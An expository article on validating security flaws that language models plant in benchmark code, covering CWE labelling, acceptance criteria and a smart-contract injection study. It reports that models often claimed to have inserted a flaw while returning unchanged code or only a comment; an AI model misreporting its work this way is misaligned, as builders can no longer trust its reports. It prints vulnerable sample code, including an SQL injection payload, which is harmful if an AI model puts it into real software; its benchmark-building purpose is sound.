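# Validating vulnerabilities that language models plant in benchmark code

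## What a planted vulnerability is and what makes it a valid test item

A planted vulnerability, also called a planted flaw or an injected vulnerability, is a security flaw that somebody has deliberately added to code, usually for testing. A benchmark of code security needs programs whose flaws its builders already know, and many builders now get these programs from a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text and code that writes code on request. The builder gives the model a working program, called the host program, and asks for a particular flaw. The model returns a modified program with a statement that it contains the flaw. The modified program is only a candidate until somebody confirms that statement. It becomes an item when the builder accepts it into the benchmark with a label that names the flaw.

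*AVIATOR* (Lbath, Amini et al., 2025) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system's requirements, design, implementation or operation that someone could accidentally trigger or intentionally exploit, violating the system's security policy. The policy violation separates a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Specialists sort vulnerabilities by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Each CWE class has a number. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, where text from a user runs as a database command, and CWE-121 is the stack-based buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of a block of its working memory.

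Pewny and Holz (2020), in *EvilCoder*, work through an example in C that reduces, with a small correction, to five lines:

```c
unsigned int len;
char local[256];
fread(&len, sizeof len, 1, f);   /* source */
if (len > 256) exit(1);          /* check  */
memcpy(local, buf, len);         /* sink   */
```

The source is the point where untrusted data enters the program, because whoever supplies the file `f` chooses the value of `len`. The sink is the sensitive operation where that data can do harm, here a copy of `len` bytes into a space that holds 256. The `if` line is the check between them. Without that check, a file that gives the length as 5,000 makes `memcpy` write far past the end of `local`, over whatever the program keeps next to it. Such a file is a proof-of-concept exploit, an input or script that triggers the flaw and produces a visible harmful effect. The effect here is most likely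 a crash, so a crash detector would serve as the oracle, the test that decides whether the exploit worked. The versions with and without the `if` line are paired items, one safe and one vulnerable, that differ by a small edit.

Benchmarks use such programs for several tasks. In detection, the system under test must determine whether the code contains a flaw, and often where. In classification, it must also identify the flaw's CWE class. Repair requires a patch that removes the flaw and leaves the program working, while exploitation requires the proof-of-concept input. In review, the system receives the code as a proposed change and must flag the dangerous line.

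### Why builders plant flaws

A tool's recall is the share of all the flaws in a program that it finds. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues, 2019) explains that nobody can list every flaw in a program of real size, so the practical substitute is to count how many already known flaws the tool reports. Planting supplies known flaws along with their exact locations. Pewny and Holz point out that the planted flaws give only a lower bound on the number in the program, because the host program may already have had vulnerabilities. A tool that reports a flaw the builder did not plant may therefore still be correct.

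Planting vulnerabilities also takes less time than collecting historical ones. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, in *LAVA*, cite earlier evaluators who needed about six months to assemble fourteen well-documented historical bugs with inputs that trigger them. The LAVA program inserts a buffer overflow into a 13,000-line utility in about 15 seconds. Planting also lets the benchmark builder choose the class of vulnerability, which matters for classes that seldom appear in public records.

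Pewny and Holz argued that freshly generated flaws stop a tool's developers from memorising the database of known bugs. The argument is stronger for LLMs, whose training data may include a published flaw along with its description and patch. But the training data may also include a popular host program, and a model that has memorised the original could detect that a line is missing.

The main alternative is to mine flaws from public vulnerability records. A benchmark builder takes an entry in a database such as the US National Vulnerability Database, finds the code change that fixed the flaw, and labels the earlier code as vulnerable. The advantage is that developers really wrote these flaws, but the labels can be inaccurate. A fix often changes functions unrelated to the flaw, and a simple labeling rule marks those as vulnerable too. Lbath and colleagues report label accuracies as low as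 25% for some mined datasets. Stricter rules or manual annotation improve accuracy but make the datasets much smaller.

### From error seeding to language models

The practice is older than computer security as a research field. Around 1970 Gerald Weinberg proposed hiding known errors in a program to keep its testers alert, an idea he took from radar stations, where the system showed operators artificial aircraft for the same reason. Harlan Mills of IBM turned error seeding into a measurement. Suppose testers find *s* of *S* seeded errors, and also *n* errors that the programmers made themselves. The simplest estimate of the total number of genuine errors is then

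*N* = *n* × *S* / *s*.

If the testers find 40 of 50 seeded errors and 20 genuine ones, the estimated total is 25 genuine errors, five of them not yet found. The location of every seeded error is known. However, the estimate assumes that seeded and genuine errors are equally easy to find, and Weinberg conceded that artificial bugs imitate real bugs less well than artificial aircraft imitate real aircraft.

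The US National Security Agency considered seeding for its studies of static analysers, programs that look for flaws in code without running it. According to NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++* (2012), the agency decided that seeded code would make such studies overly complex and would cover too few constructs, so it wrote small artificial programs instead. Each targets one type of flaw, and most also contain similar code without the flaw for comparison. Staff wrote the flaws by hand, and a template engine then generated most of the cases by wrapping each flaw in different control and data flows. One variant, for example, puts the code inside `if (5 == 5)`. Juliet's first release, in December 2010, had more than 59,000 cases in C, C++ and Java.

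Every case in the Juliet test suite was meant to contain a known flaw of a known class at a known place. No case had an exploit to prove this, so it depended on the authors' care, and it was not always true. *Juliet 1.3 Test Suite* (Black, 2018) describes corrections to 21,552 files, some of which had lacked the intended bug. The cases are also toy programs, and the NSA's own guide warns that tools may report flaws in them that they would rarely report in natural code.

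Two systems revived seeding in 2016 and automated it with fixed rules. One of them, LAVA (Dolan-Gavitt et al.), runs the host program on a sample input and tracks which input bytes reach which variables. It looks for values that are close copies of input bytes and hardly affect the path the program takes. At a point the program reaches later in the run, it adds code that uses such a value to corrupt a pointer or a length, but only if the value equals a magic number. In one example the destination of a copy changes from `d` to `d+(b==0x6c617661)*b`, where the constant spells "lava" in ASCII. LAVA then compiles the result and runs it on an input containing the magic number. In tests of 2,000 randomly chosen insertions in each of four programs, the share that crashed in the way that indicates an overflow ranged from 9.6% to 53.2%. LAVA discards the rest, so every remaining flaw comes with an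 input that triggers it, though not with a full exploit that would give an attacker control. LAVA covered little beyond buffer overflows, and the code it added did not resemble the rest of the program.

EvilCoder, which Pewny and Holz presented in December 2016, works the other way round. It traces data from a sink back to a source, finds the check in between, and removes or weakens it. The result looks more like a mistake a careless programmer might make. Pewny and Holz made the flaws "potentially exploitable by design" but did not verify that any input could satisfy the conditions for exploiting them, because generating exploits automatically is a hard problem of its own. They did reconstruct one real, published vulnerability from its patched version. Kashyap and colleagues judge EvilCoder's output unsuitable for estimating recall because the flaws were not verified as exploitable.

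The trade-off between the two systems applies to injectors in general. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) notes that an injector that follows a recorded run can place flaws only in code that the run reached, while one that places them anywhere cannot tell whether an attacker could trigger them. Bug-Injector, by Kashyap and colleagues, also uses recorded runs but covers a wider range of flaws, with templates for 55 CWE classes. It searches the recording for a moment when the program's variables satisfy a template's preconditions (a pointer is null, say), inserts the template's faulty code there, and keeps the run's input as a witness. The final test checks only that the preconditions hold, not that the flaw causes harm, so the guarantee depends on the quality of the template.

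Neural injectors came next. According to Lbath and colleagues, VulGen and its successors VinJ and VGX extracted patterns of edits from real security fixes and used a trained model to choose where in new code to apply them. The resulting edits were closer to what developers write but were limited to the extracted patterns, so VGX supports only 23 CWE classes. LLM injectors don't have this limit. AVIATOR, built by Lbath and colleagues, splits the work of planting a flaw among several LLM agents and supports 133 classes. *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models* (Migliaccio, Natella and colleagues, 2026) targets 49 types of flaw in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

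Using LLMs to plant vulnerabilities gave up a guarantee that LAVA provided. Every LAVA flaw that reached the benchmark had crashed the program, but an LLM's output has no guarantee beyond the builder's own checks. Those checks can reject most candidates, as in the smart-contract study, where 32 of 193 distinct candidates survived.

### Five conditions for a valid item

The checks must establish more than the presence of a flaw. A candidate belongs in a benchmark if it meets five conditions.

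1. The flaw is present, and an attacker can trigger it. Code that merely looks like an instance of its class is a superficial flaw. Some 5,000 Juliet cases for CWE-78, operating-system command injection, compiled and ran on Unix but injected no command, as Black reports, because the call to the shell lacked the `-c` option that makes it execute a string.

2. The flaw belongs to the class on the label. A real vulnerability of another class is an off-target flaw. Black found Juliet cases filed under stack-based overflow whose buffer sat on the heap, a different region of memory with a CWE class of its own.

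3. The planted edit causes the flaw. While developing EvilCoder, Pewny and Holz came across host code in which they could find no check to remove, because the code was already vulnerable. The example they print has a similar problem: it declares the length as a signed integer, so a negative length passes the test `len > 256`, and `memcpy` then reads it as an enormous positive number. (The version above uses an unsigned integer to avoid this.)

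4. The program otherwise works as before. When Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tried replacing a safer string-copying function with a riskier one throughout the command shell bash, the program crashed immediately.

5. Surface clues do not give the label away. A surface clue is any feature of the text, such as a name or a comment, that reveals the answer without analysis of the flaw. Migliaccio and colleagues instruct their model to mark the altered line with the comment `// VULN HERE`, which helps the validator and would hand the answer to any system that saw the file with the comment still in it.

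The conditions that matter most depend on the task. Detection scores are least reliable when the planted flaw is missing or the code contains clues to it. A flaw of the wrong class matters little unless the task also requires naming the class. Repair tasks depend on the third and fourth conditions. If the vulnerability predates the edit, a patch that restores the original line will pass as a repair but leave the program open to attack. If the edit also broke an unrelated function, a correct security patch may still fail the program's tests.

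The fourth condition needs careful wording because a planted flaw must change behaviour somewhere. Migliaccio and colleagues sensibly accept a change that is the direct effect of the intended defect, provided that the contract behaves like the original on inputs unrelated to that defect. They reject any other change, such as a `Kill` function that no longer terminates the contract.

### Realism is a separate matter

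An item can satisfy all five conditions and still be a contrived flaw, which an attacker can trigger but no developer would plausibly have written. The LAVA example comes close. The overflow is real and of the right class, the edit causes it, and the program runs normally on other inputs. Renaming the helper functions that LAVA adds would remove the crudest clue, but it would still be hard to imagine a programmer writing code that adds a number to a pointer only when four bytes of a file spell a particular word.

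Lbath and colleagues include realism in their definition of a good injection, alongside preserved function and a minimal number of edits. Realism is arguably better treated separately, because it comes in degrees and depends on what the benchmark is for, whereas a builder can check each of the five conditions, at least in principle, by running or examining the item. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, for instance, require that a planted flaw appear on only a tiny fraction of inputs, because otherwise anybody could find it by running the program. Kashyap and colleagues reply that this requirement suits tests of fuzzers, tools that run a program on many mutated inputs, but is unnecessary for testing static analysers. They add that the code behind some famous bugs, including Heartbleed, executes on most inputs.

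Realism also depends partly on the mix of flaws in a benchmark. Juliet tests each type of flaw once, however common or rare it is in practice, so its mix would be unnatural even if every program in it were realistic. The surviving smart contracts of Migliaccio and colleagues are heavily skewed towards missing or faulty checks, which a small local edit can produce. Even if every contract is a valid item, a tool's score on the set would be weak evidence of how well it finds other kinds of flaw. Bundt and colleagues compared planted and natural flaws and found that fuzzers discovered the planted ones significantly more easily, even though each planted flaw came with an input that proved it was real.

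## Defining the flaw before planting it

Whether a planted flaw is genuine and correctly labelled depends on what its CWE class means, so a benchmark builder who asks a model for an SQL injection has to know beforehand what would count as one. The CWE entry is not a complete definition, because entries overlap and each describes a weakness, which is not necessarily a vulnerability.

### How the catalogue is arranged

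The CWE catalogue holds more than 900 weaknesses at four levels of abstraction, according to MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance*. The branch that contains SQL injection has an entry at every level:

| Level | What an entry describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The most abstract kind of weakness | CWE-707, improper neutralization |
| Class | A general fault, usually in no particular language or technology | CWE-74, injection |
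| Base | A fault specific enough to detect and prevent | CWE-89, SQL injection |
| Variant | A fault tied to a particular language, product or technology | CWE-564, SQL injection through Hibernate, a Java database library |

"Neutralization" means quoting, escaping or removing characters that the receiving program would otherwise treat as commands.

MITRE asks labellers to choose a base or variant entry whenever possible, and a class only if no accurate lower entry exists. It prohibits labelling flaws with categories, which only group entries. MITRE notes on each entry whether its use is allowed, discouraged or prohibited. It discourages CWE-20, improper input validation. According to a copy of the catalogue data on Hugging Face, this is because labellers pick CWE-20 when they know little about a flaw, and often when the program transforms its input wrongly rather than failing to validate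 it. For example, O'Reilly is a valid surname, as MITRE's *CWE-89* (SQL injection) points out, but its apostrophe can break a query that does not escape it.

The label should also name the root cause, such as "missing authentication". "Gain privileges" describes what an attacker achieves, and "unauthenticated remote attacker" describes who can attack, so neither names a weakness.

Even with this guidance, one flaw can fit several entries. A stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121) is also an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) and, more generally, a memory-bounds error (CWE-119). The hierarchy also differs between MITRE's "views" of the catalogue. In the research view, the parent of CWE-89 is CWE-943, a class for faulty data queries, but in the simplified view for published vulnerabilities it is CWE-74. A benchmark that gives partial credit by distance in the tree would therefore give different scores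 under the two views.

A flaw is also hard to specify when it belongs to a chain, which MITRE defines as a set of weaknesses that must be reachable one after another to produce an exploitable vulnerability. In the example that Pewny and Holz printed, the conversion of a signed length to an unsigned one (CWE-195) leads to an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). A crash detector would detect the write, but the conversion is the root cause. A builder who asks a model for CWE-787 needs to decide beforehand whether to accept such code.

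### How often official bodies disagree

The public record of vulnerabilities gives some idea of how much discretion these rules allow. Every published vulnerability receives an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The organisation that publishes the record (a CVE Numbering Authority) can supply a CWE label, and analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may assign their own.

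*Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (Alfasi, Shapira and Bremler Barr, 2024) compared the NVD with the database of the software company Red Hat. Of the vulnerabilities with a CWE label in both, 44.3% had different labels. For CVE-2023-38545, a flaw in the download tool curl, the label was CWE-787 in the NVD and the broader CWE-119 in Red Hat's database. Neither label is exactly wrong, so the 44.3% is not an error rate.

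NVD's own comparisons can count two labels as aligned even when they differ. NVD's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) compares 42 labels from the security company VulnCheck with those of analysts at NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database. It counts 25 of them (59.5%) as aligned, but only 17 of those are identical. In the other eight, VulnCheck chose a narrower entry than NIST, such as CWE-121 where NIST had CWE-787. NVD's *CWE Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) U.S. Civilian Government* (2026) reports a much higher rate for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, at 20 of 23, though both samples are small.

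A larger audit tries to separate imprecise labels from wrong ones. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, built an LLM system called CWEAgent that reads a vulnerability's advisory, patch and code and picks a CWE without seeing the NVD's choice. A second model then judged the disagreements. Across 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software the results were:

| Outcome | Share |
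|---|---|
| Both chose the same CWE | 49.70% |
| They differed, but the NVD label was defensible | 31.37% |
| The evidence contradicted the NVD label | 3.63% |
| The NVD was right and CWEAgent was wrong | 15.30% |

The first figure understates how exact the NVD is, because it also reflects CWEAgent's mistakes. But CWEAgent chooses only among entries that MITRE allows as labels, so it can never match an NVD label such as CWE-20. More than 16% of the NVD's assignments use discouraged or prohibited entries. Nong and colleagues checked by hand the 564 labels that the evidence seemed to contradict and confirmed 434 errors, about 2.8% of the whole set. Four in five of these errors named a weakness from a different family. In one case, the NVD labelled a flaw in an encryption program as exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200). The actual fault was reusing a number that the cipher must never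 use twice with the same key (CWE-323), which led to the exposure.

Disagreement over labels is probably less worrying for planted flaws than for mined ones, because the builder of a planted flaw has the edit itself, while a labeller of a public record often works from a short description of an incident. But knowing the edit does not remove the largest source of disagreement, which is the overlap between entries.

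Labels also go out of date. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) compared vulnerability datasets with the NVD's labels of December 2024 and found agreement of 74.83% for PrimeVul, 70.97% for BigVul and 43.01% for DiverseVul. They attribute the mismatches largely to outdated or missing annotations. MITRE's advice on an entry can also change, as Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Abstraction* notes, so each item's label should include the catalogue version used. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), MITRE's Alec Summers reports growing use of base and variant entries, which is a sign of improvement, though the quality of labels still varies.

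### From a catalogue entry to acceptance criteria

A builder can separate MITRE's definition of CWE-89 into three parts. The source is the "externally-influenced input" from which the program constructs an SQL command. The sink is the component that receives the command, normally a database. The missing or broken protection is the program's failure to neutralise special elements that could modify the intended command.

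The definition deliberately omits who the attacker is and whether they can reach the code, because MITRE defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability "under certain circumstances". It becomes a vulnerability only when somebody can exploit it, so the builder of a benchmark has to specify the circumstances that make it exploitable.

For a web shop where customers log in and list their invoices for a given year, the acceptance criteria for an SQL injection might read as follows.

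| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attacker and trust boundary | A logged-in customer can reach the code by sending web requests. The customer has no direct access to the server or the database. |
| Source | The customer controls the value of `year` in the request. |
| Sink | The program sends SQL text containing that value to the database. |
| Missing or broken protection | Nothing on the way binds, escapes or restricts the value so that the database must treat it as data. |
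| Expected harm | SQL syntax in `year` changes the query, which then returns other customers' invoices. |
| Disqualifying conditions | The value is fixed or always a number; no request leads to the query; or an ordinary year already returns other customers' invoices. |

The disqualifying conditions partly repeat the other rows in negative form, but they are worth writing out because, as Nong and colleagues found, MITRE's catalogue entries usually describe what a weakness is and rarely what it is not. Nong and colleagues had a model draft "non-examples" for all 842 allowed entries. The non-examples for out-of-bounds writes include out-of-bounds reads, null-pointer errors and use of memory after the program has released it. The researchers also record the security property that each weakness breaks, which is often the quickest way to tell neighbouring classes apart.

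Untrusted data does not always arrive in a web request, so the definition of a source needs some thought. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Langroid, a framework for LLM applications, where an attacker induces the model to write a malicious expression that the program then evaluates. The immediate source is the model's output, so a builder whose criteria listed only request parameters would wrongly reject such an item. The paper's manual procedure also provides a reasonable order for applying the criteria. Ma and colleagues identified where the attacker's data enters, traced it to the vulnerable operation, and only then decided on the class. They left out cases with insufficient evidence.

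A benchmark builder can give annotators the finished criteria as a common standard but withhold them from the model that plants the flaw, so that the model does not write code to fit the criteria's wording.

### A worked example: SQL injection

The original shop passes the year to the database separately from the query. Here is a candidate, in Python, that meets all the criteria:

```python
@app.get("/invoices")
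def invoices():
    year = request.args["year"]                      # source
    return find_invoices(session["user_id"], year)

def find_invoices(user, year):
    sql = f"SELECT id, total FROM invoices WHERE owner = {user} AND year = {year}"
    return db.execute(sql).fetchall()                # sink
```

The login code sets `user_id` to the customer's account number, so the customer cannot alter it. But the program pastes `year` into the query as it arrives. If customer 7 sends `2026 OR 1=1` as the year, the condition becomes

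```sql
WHERE owner = 7 AND year = 2026 OR 1=1
```

SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, and `1=1` is always true, so the database returns every invoice in the table. MITRE's entry has a similar example, in which the attacker's text also bypasses a condition that limits results to the user's own records.

Now suppose that the injecting model leaves `find_invoices` exactly as above but changes the line that sets the year:

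```python
    year = "2026"
```

This candidate fails the source criterion. The query still looks like a textbook injection because it pastes a value into SQL text, but that value is a constant that no customer can influence.

The model might instead write:

```python
    year = int(request.args["year"])
```

The customer controls the source again, and the value still reaches the sink. But Python raises an error when it tries to convert `2026 OR 1=1`, and any value it accepts goes into the query as a plain number. This candidate fails the protection criterion because the conversion prevents injection, as escaping would. A careful reviewer might still object to the style, since a later change could remove the conversion, but the current code can't be exploited.

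In another candidate, the invoice page uses a new, safe function, and the old `find_invoices` stays in the file with no caller. This candidate fails the attacker criterion because no request reaches the faulty code. It would meet the criterion if the program were a library with `find_invoices` among its public functions, because other programs could then pass it untrusted data. As it stands, the program is invalid as a vulnerable item. It is also a doubtful choice for a safe item, because the unused function still contains the weakness that CWE-89 describes and a tool could reasonably report it.

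The last failure is harder to catch, because an attacker really can steal the data:

```python
def find_invoices(user, year):
    sql = "SELECT id, total FROM invoices WHERE year = ?"
    return db.execute(sql, (year,)).fetchall()
```

The question mark makes the database treat the year strictly as a value, so the protection against SQL injection is in place. The model has removed the restriction to the customer's own invoices, so a customer who requests the year 2026 in the normal way receives everyone's invoices for that year. This is an off-target flaw, and its natural label is CWE-862, missing authorization. It fails both the protection criterion for CWE-89 and the harm criterion, because the attack doesn't depend on SQL syntax in the input. If the harm criterion had required only that the attacker can read other customers' invoices, an exploit that checked for this would have confirmed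 the wrong flaw.

Access-control faults and SQL injection sometimes occur together in real software. In the VulnCheck comparison, NIST's analysts assigned CWE-89 (SQL injection) to a vulnerability that VulnCheck had labeled only as missing authentication (CWE-306). The stated reason was that more weaknesses applied than VulnCheck had listed.

### What a single function cannot show

The text of `find_invoices` is identical in the genuine version and in the versions with the constant, the integer conversion and the missing caller. A detector that sees only this function has to give the same answer for all four, so it will be wrong about the genuine version if it answers "safe" and wrong about the other three if it answers "vulnerable".

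Li and colleagues accept a vulnerability into their benchmark, BenchVul, only if it is genuine, a reader can understand it from the function alone, and its CWE label is correct. Seven researchers reviewed a sample and judged that 253 of 275 pairs met all three criteria. Limiting the benchmark to single-function flaws keeps the items clean, but it excludes flaws that depend on how parts of a program interact.

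Such a rule is likely to work worst for authorisation flaws, because the code may never state who may see what. The audit by Nong and colleagues offers suggestive evidence. CWEAgent was wrong in 7.0% of cases where the NVD label was SQL injection, 35.3% where it was missing authorization, and 39.6% where it was incorrect authorization (CWE-863), even though it could consult the advisory and the patch. Without a rule that customers may see only their own invoices, the missing restriction in the shop could pass for a design choice.

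The alternative is to supply the context. The invoice item would need the code path from the web request to the query, including every conversion and check, the login code that sets `user_id`, and a short statement of who the attacker is and what each user may see. MITRE describes an attack that appends a second command to delete the table's contents, which works on servers that accept several commands at once but only produces an error on Oracle. An item whose expected harm is deletion must therefore name the database and its settings. The simplest way to include all this is to ship the whole program in runnable form, though that makes the item longer and the task harder.

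### One correct label or several

In a classification task, the builder can require one exact CWE or accept any from a set. This choice can change scores by more than ten points. Nong and colleagues tested four systems on 100 vulnerabilities, first counting only exact matches and then also counting alternatives they judged defensible. Two of the systems were general-purpose models answering a single prompt, and another, TreeVul, is an older classifier trained on code changes.

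| System | Exact label | Defensible labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CWEAgent | 85% | 92% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus, single prompt | 74% | 83% |
| TreeVul | 52% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, single prompt | 46% | 59% |

The ranking stays the same, but the weaker systems gain more, which narrows the gap between best and worst from 39 points to 33. The scores moved this much even though two authors had picked these 100 cases because both agreed that the NVD label clearly captured the root cause, and had thrown out any that seemed ambiguous. The effect could well be larger on less carefully chosen items.

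Strict scoring marks some correct analyses as wrong and favours systems that have learned the labeller's habits. A system that answers CWE-121 for a stack overflow labelled CWE-787 gets no credit, even though its answer is more precise than the label. But a broad set of accepted answers can reward vagueness. Suppose a benchmark contains only SQL injection, operating-system command injection and cross-site scripting (where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser). All three sit below CWE-74 in the catalogue, so a system that always answered CWE-74 would score 0% under strict labels and 100% if the accepted sets included every broader entry, without distinguishing between the flaws.

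A sensible set of acceptable labels is therefore narrow, and the builder fixes it before testing any system. Judging each unexpected answer afterwards, as Nong and colleagues did, is legitimate for an audit but gives a benchmark's owner too much influence over the result. The CWE-CVE Benchmark, a proposed specification for datasets that link vulnerabilities to CWEs, would leave out deprecated, obsolete and prohibited entries and record how far different authorities agree on each label. Planted flaws have no labels from numbering authorities to compare, but the builder can choose classes with clear boundaries. In the audit, CWEAgent and the NVD agreed exactly on 83.9% of the NVD's SQL injections but on only 21.8% of its use-after-free flaws (CWE-416), although 93.3% of the labels for the latter were defensible. Use-after-free items therefore need a set of acceptable labels far more than SQL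 injections do.

The strict label for the invoice item is CWE-89, which describes the flaw better than any other entry in the catalogue. CWE-564 would also be a strict label only if the shop used Hibernate. CWE-943 and CWE-74 are accurate but less informative, so a builder might report them separately as partial credit. CWE-20 should get no credit because MITRE advises against using it. CWE-862 should get none either, because the query still contains the restriction to the customer's own invoices.

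## Generating candidates and discarding failed injections

Once benchmark builders have decided what counts as a flaw, they can have a model plant it in as many programs as their budget allows. Most of the effort then goes into discarding failed attempts. In their smart-contract study, Migliaccio and colleagues counted the contracts after every step. The injecting model produced 997 contracts, and 32 entered the dataset.

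### Choosing the host code

Migliaccio and colleagues started with 47,398 real contracts from SmartBugs, a research collection that comes with the output of nine static analysers. They kept the 2,862 contracts (6%) on which none of the nine had reported anything, and chose 14 that differed in purpose, length and complexity. They then ran three analysers, Remix, Slither and Solhint, on the 14. The tools found no issues in eight and minor issues in two. The other four used versions of Solidity, the contracts' programming language, that were too old for the tools to assess fully, so the researchers inspected them by hand.

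A builder can also start from the fixed version of code that once had a flaw. *Exploring and Improving Real-World Vulnerability Data Generation via Prompting Large Language Models* (Yi, Nong and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,000 samples of C code, half synthetic and half from real projects. Such code has at least one place where a flaw fits, which probably makes planting one easier than in arbitrary code. The original flaw may also have been in the injecting model's training data, in which case the model only has to reproduce it.

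### Matching flaws to hosts

Many flaws don't fit a given program. For example, planting a signature-checking flaw in a contract that never checks cryptographic signatures would require new code. Migliaccio and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-Coder, a 14-billion-parameter code model, judge which of 49 flaw types a small local edit could introduce into each of the 14 contracts. In the prompt, they ruled out new functions and variables and told the model to answer no when unsure. The model judged each pair of contract and flaw type ten times, and the researchers kept a pair if more than half the answers were yes. Only 25 of the 49 types passed for at least one contract.

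The researchers checked 108 of the 6,860 answers by hand and agreed with 75.9%. The model had wrongly accepted 3 pairs and wrongly rejected 23. Wrong rejections don't harm the labels, but they narrow the range of flaws available to plant.

Lbath and colleagues tell AVIATOR which class of flaw to inject. One of its models then lists whatever currently prevents that flaw, such as a bounds check, to give the injecting model specific targets. This approach works badly for vague classes. MITRE advises labellers to replace the group of CWE entries about confidentiality with the more specific weakness behind the disclosure. One of four injections from this group succeeded, compared with three of four when the researchers requested a specific weakness instead. Four samples are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with the case for writing acceptance criteria first.

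### Asking for a small edit

The smart-contract study used Llama 3 8B, a small general-purpose model, to inject flaws. The model had outperformed four other small models in a trial with a single flaw type, and it fitted on the one graphics card available. The prompt contained a description of the flaw, a safe and a vulnerable code example, and the contract. It required the model to change exactly one function, add no functions, variables or libraries, keep the order of the statements, and return code that compiles.

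One flaw type that suits these rules is "wrong caller identification". In simplified form, the edit looks like this:

```diff
 modifier onlyOwner() {
-    require(msg.sender == owner);
+    require(tx.origin == owner);
     _;
 }
```

The modifier is a check that runs before any function reserved for the contract's owner. `msg.sender` is whoever called the contract directly, while `tx.origin` is the account that started the whole chain of calls. If an attacker persuades the owner to use a malicious contract, that contract can call this one, and the new check allows the call because the owner started the chain. The owner's direct calls still work, and calls started by anyone else still fail.

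SolidiFI, an older injector, plants the same flaw by adding a new function that contains the `tx.origin` test. It leaves the contract's real access control unchanged, so the flaw doesn't affect the program's logic. Migliaccio and colleagues could run SolidiFI on only three of their contracts, where it planted 110 flaws.

Other prompts rely more on examples. *VulScribeR* (Daneshvar, Nong and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a clean function and a similar vulnerable one, and asks it to work the vulnerable function's logic into the clean one. The prompt marks the vulnerable lines as high priority but never names the flaw or its class. In Yi and colleagues' method, VICS ("vulnerability-introducing code-change semantics"), the model first explains, for up to three real pairs of code, how the change from safe to vulnerable created the flaw. It then summarises the pattern and applies it to the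 new host.

### Removing duplicates

Llama 3 attempted each eligible pair of contract and flaw type ten times. After normalizing whitespace, Migliaccio and colleagues found that 804 of the 997 results (81%) were duplicates, which left 193 distinct candidates from eight of the 14 contracts. Further runs would therefore have added little variety. They had kept the model's default sampling settings so that others could reproduce the results. They suggest that more randomness, reworded prompts or a mix of models might increase variety, but they tried none of these.

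The comparison is textual, so two contracts that differ only in a variable name count as distinct, and 193 probably overstates the number of different edits.

### The four checks

The 193 distinct candidates then went through four checks.

| After this step | Contracts left | Removed at this step | Share of the 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | 193 | 804 of 997 | 100% |
| Compiling and running | 150 | 43 (22%) | 77.7% |
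| Inspecting the edit | 89 | 61 (41%) | 46.1% |
| Checking ordinary behaviour | 44 | 45 (51%) | 22.8% |
| Confirming the flaw | 32 | 12 (27%) | 16.6% |

The first check required a contract to compile, deploy and respond to a call to at least one relevant function without an immediate error. Nearly all the failures were compilation errors, and 40 of the 43 involved old versions of Solidity. In 26 cases the model had used a construct that the contract's compiler did not yet support. These failures had more to do with the age of the host contracts than with the difficulty of planting a flaw.

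A human evaluator carried out the other three checks. The evaluator first compared each candidate with its original to see whether anything had changed, whether the edit followed the prompt's rules, and whether it matched the expected pattern of the flaw. Yi and colleagues found that models often claimed to have added a flaw but returned the code unchanged. This accounted for 97% of GPT-4o's failures on the synthetic code and 54% on the real code. In one of their examples, the model added only a comment labelling the code as an out-of-bounds read. A program can easily catch such cases. AVIATOR compares the two versions line by line and, if they differ only in whitespace or comments, has a model try again, up to ten times.

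Next, the evaluator checked that, apart from the planted flaw, the contract still worked as before for its ordinary users. Migliaccio and colleagues call this the business logic check. Finally, the evaluator simulated a sequence of transactions to confirm that an attacker could reach the flaw and profit from it. One person made all these judgements, and the study did not measure whether a second evaluator would have agreed.

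### Why ordinary behaviour is hard to preserve

The paper calls the business-logic check the main bottleneck. That check rejected the highest proportion of the contracts that reached it (51%), but the inspection of the edit removed more contracts in total, 61 compared with 45.

The rejection rate may be high because the business-logic check is the first to test how the contract behaves for users who aren't attacking it. Compiling and comparing edits test the program's text, and a model can pass both by imitating an example. To pass the business-logic check, a model that edits one function has to predict the effect on every use of that function, and the number of cases grows with the number of branches. Consistent with this, short contracts with little branching passed most often. The rejected candidates included contracts that let users transfer money they did not have and contracts that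 updated stored data in ways unrelated to the flaw.

Migliaccio and colleagues propose to automate this check by differential testing, which runs the original and the modified contract on the same representative inputs and compares the results. For the `tx.origin` edit, the two versions would agree when the owner or a stranger calls directly, and differ only when the owner's call passes through another contract. The method would reduce the manual work, but the builder would still have to decide which differences belong to the flaw.

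### What survived

The survivors skewed towards missing or faulty checks, as did the initial screen, where such flaws made up 11 of the 25 types that passed. These flaws also had the highest survival rates afterwards. This may be partly because ordinary users pass the checks anyway, so deleting one changes nothing for them, whereas an edit to the way a contract calculates or sends payments can affect everybody.

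The number of types among the 32 survivors is unclear. The paper's abstract gives 25, but according to the body, 25 types passed the initial screen and coverage narrowed substantially after that.

The low yield might be due to using a small model on limited hardware, so Migliaccio and colleagues repeated the injection on three simple contracts with Claude Sonnet 5, a much more capable commercial model. Nine of its 25 candidates (36%) passed every check. These were again mostly local flaws, such as wrong caller identification, typographical errors and unchecked calls. The evaluator rejected every candidate that involved arithmetic, payments, transaction order, or reentrancy, where an outside contract calls back before the first call has finished.

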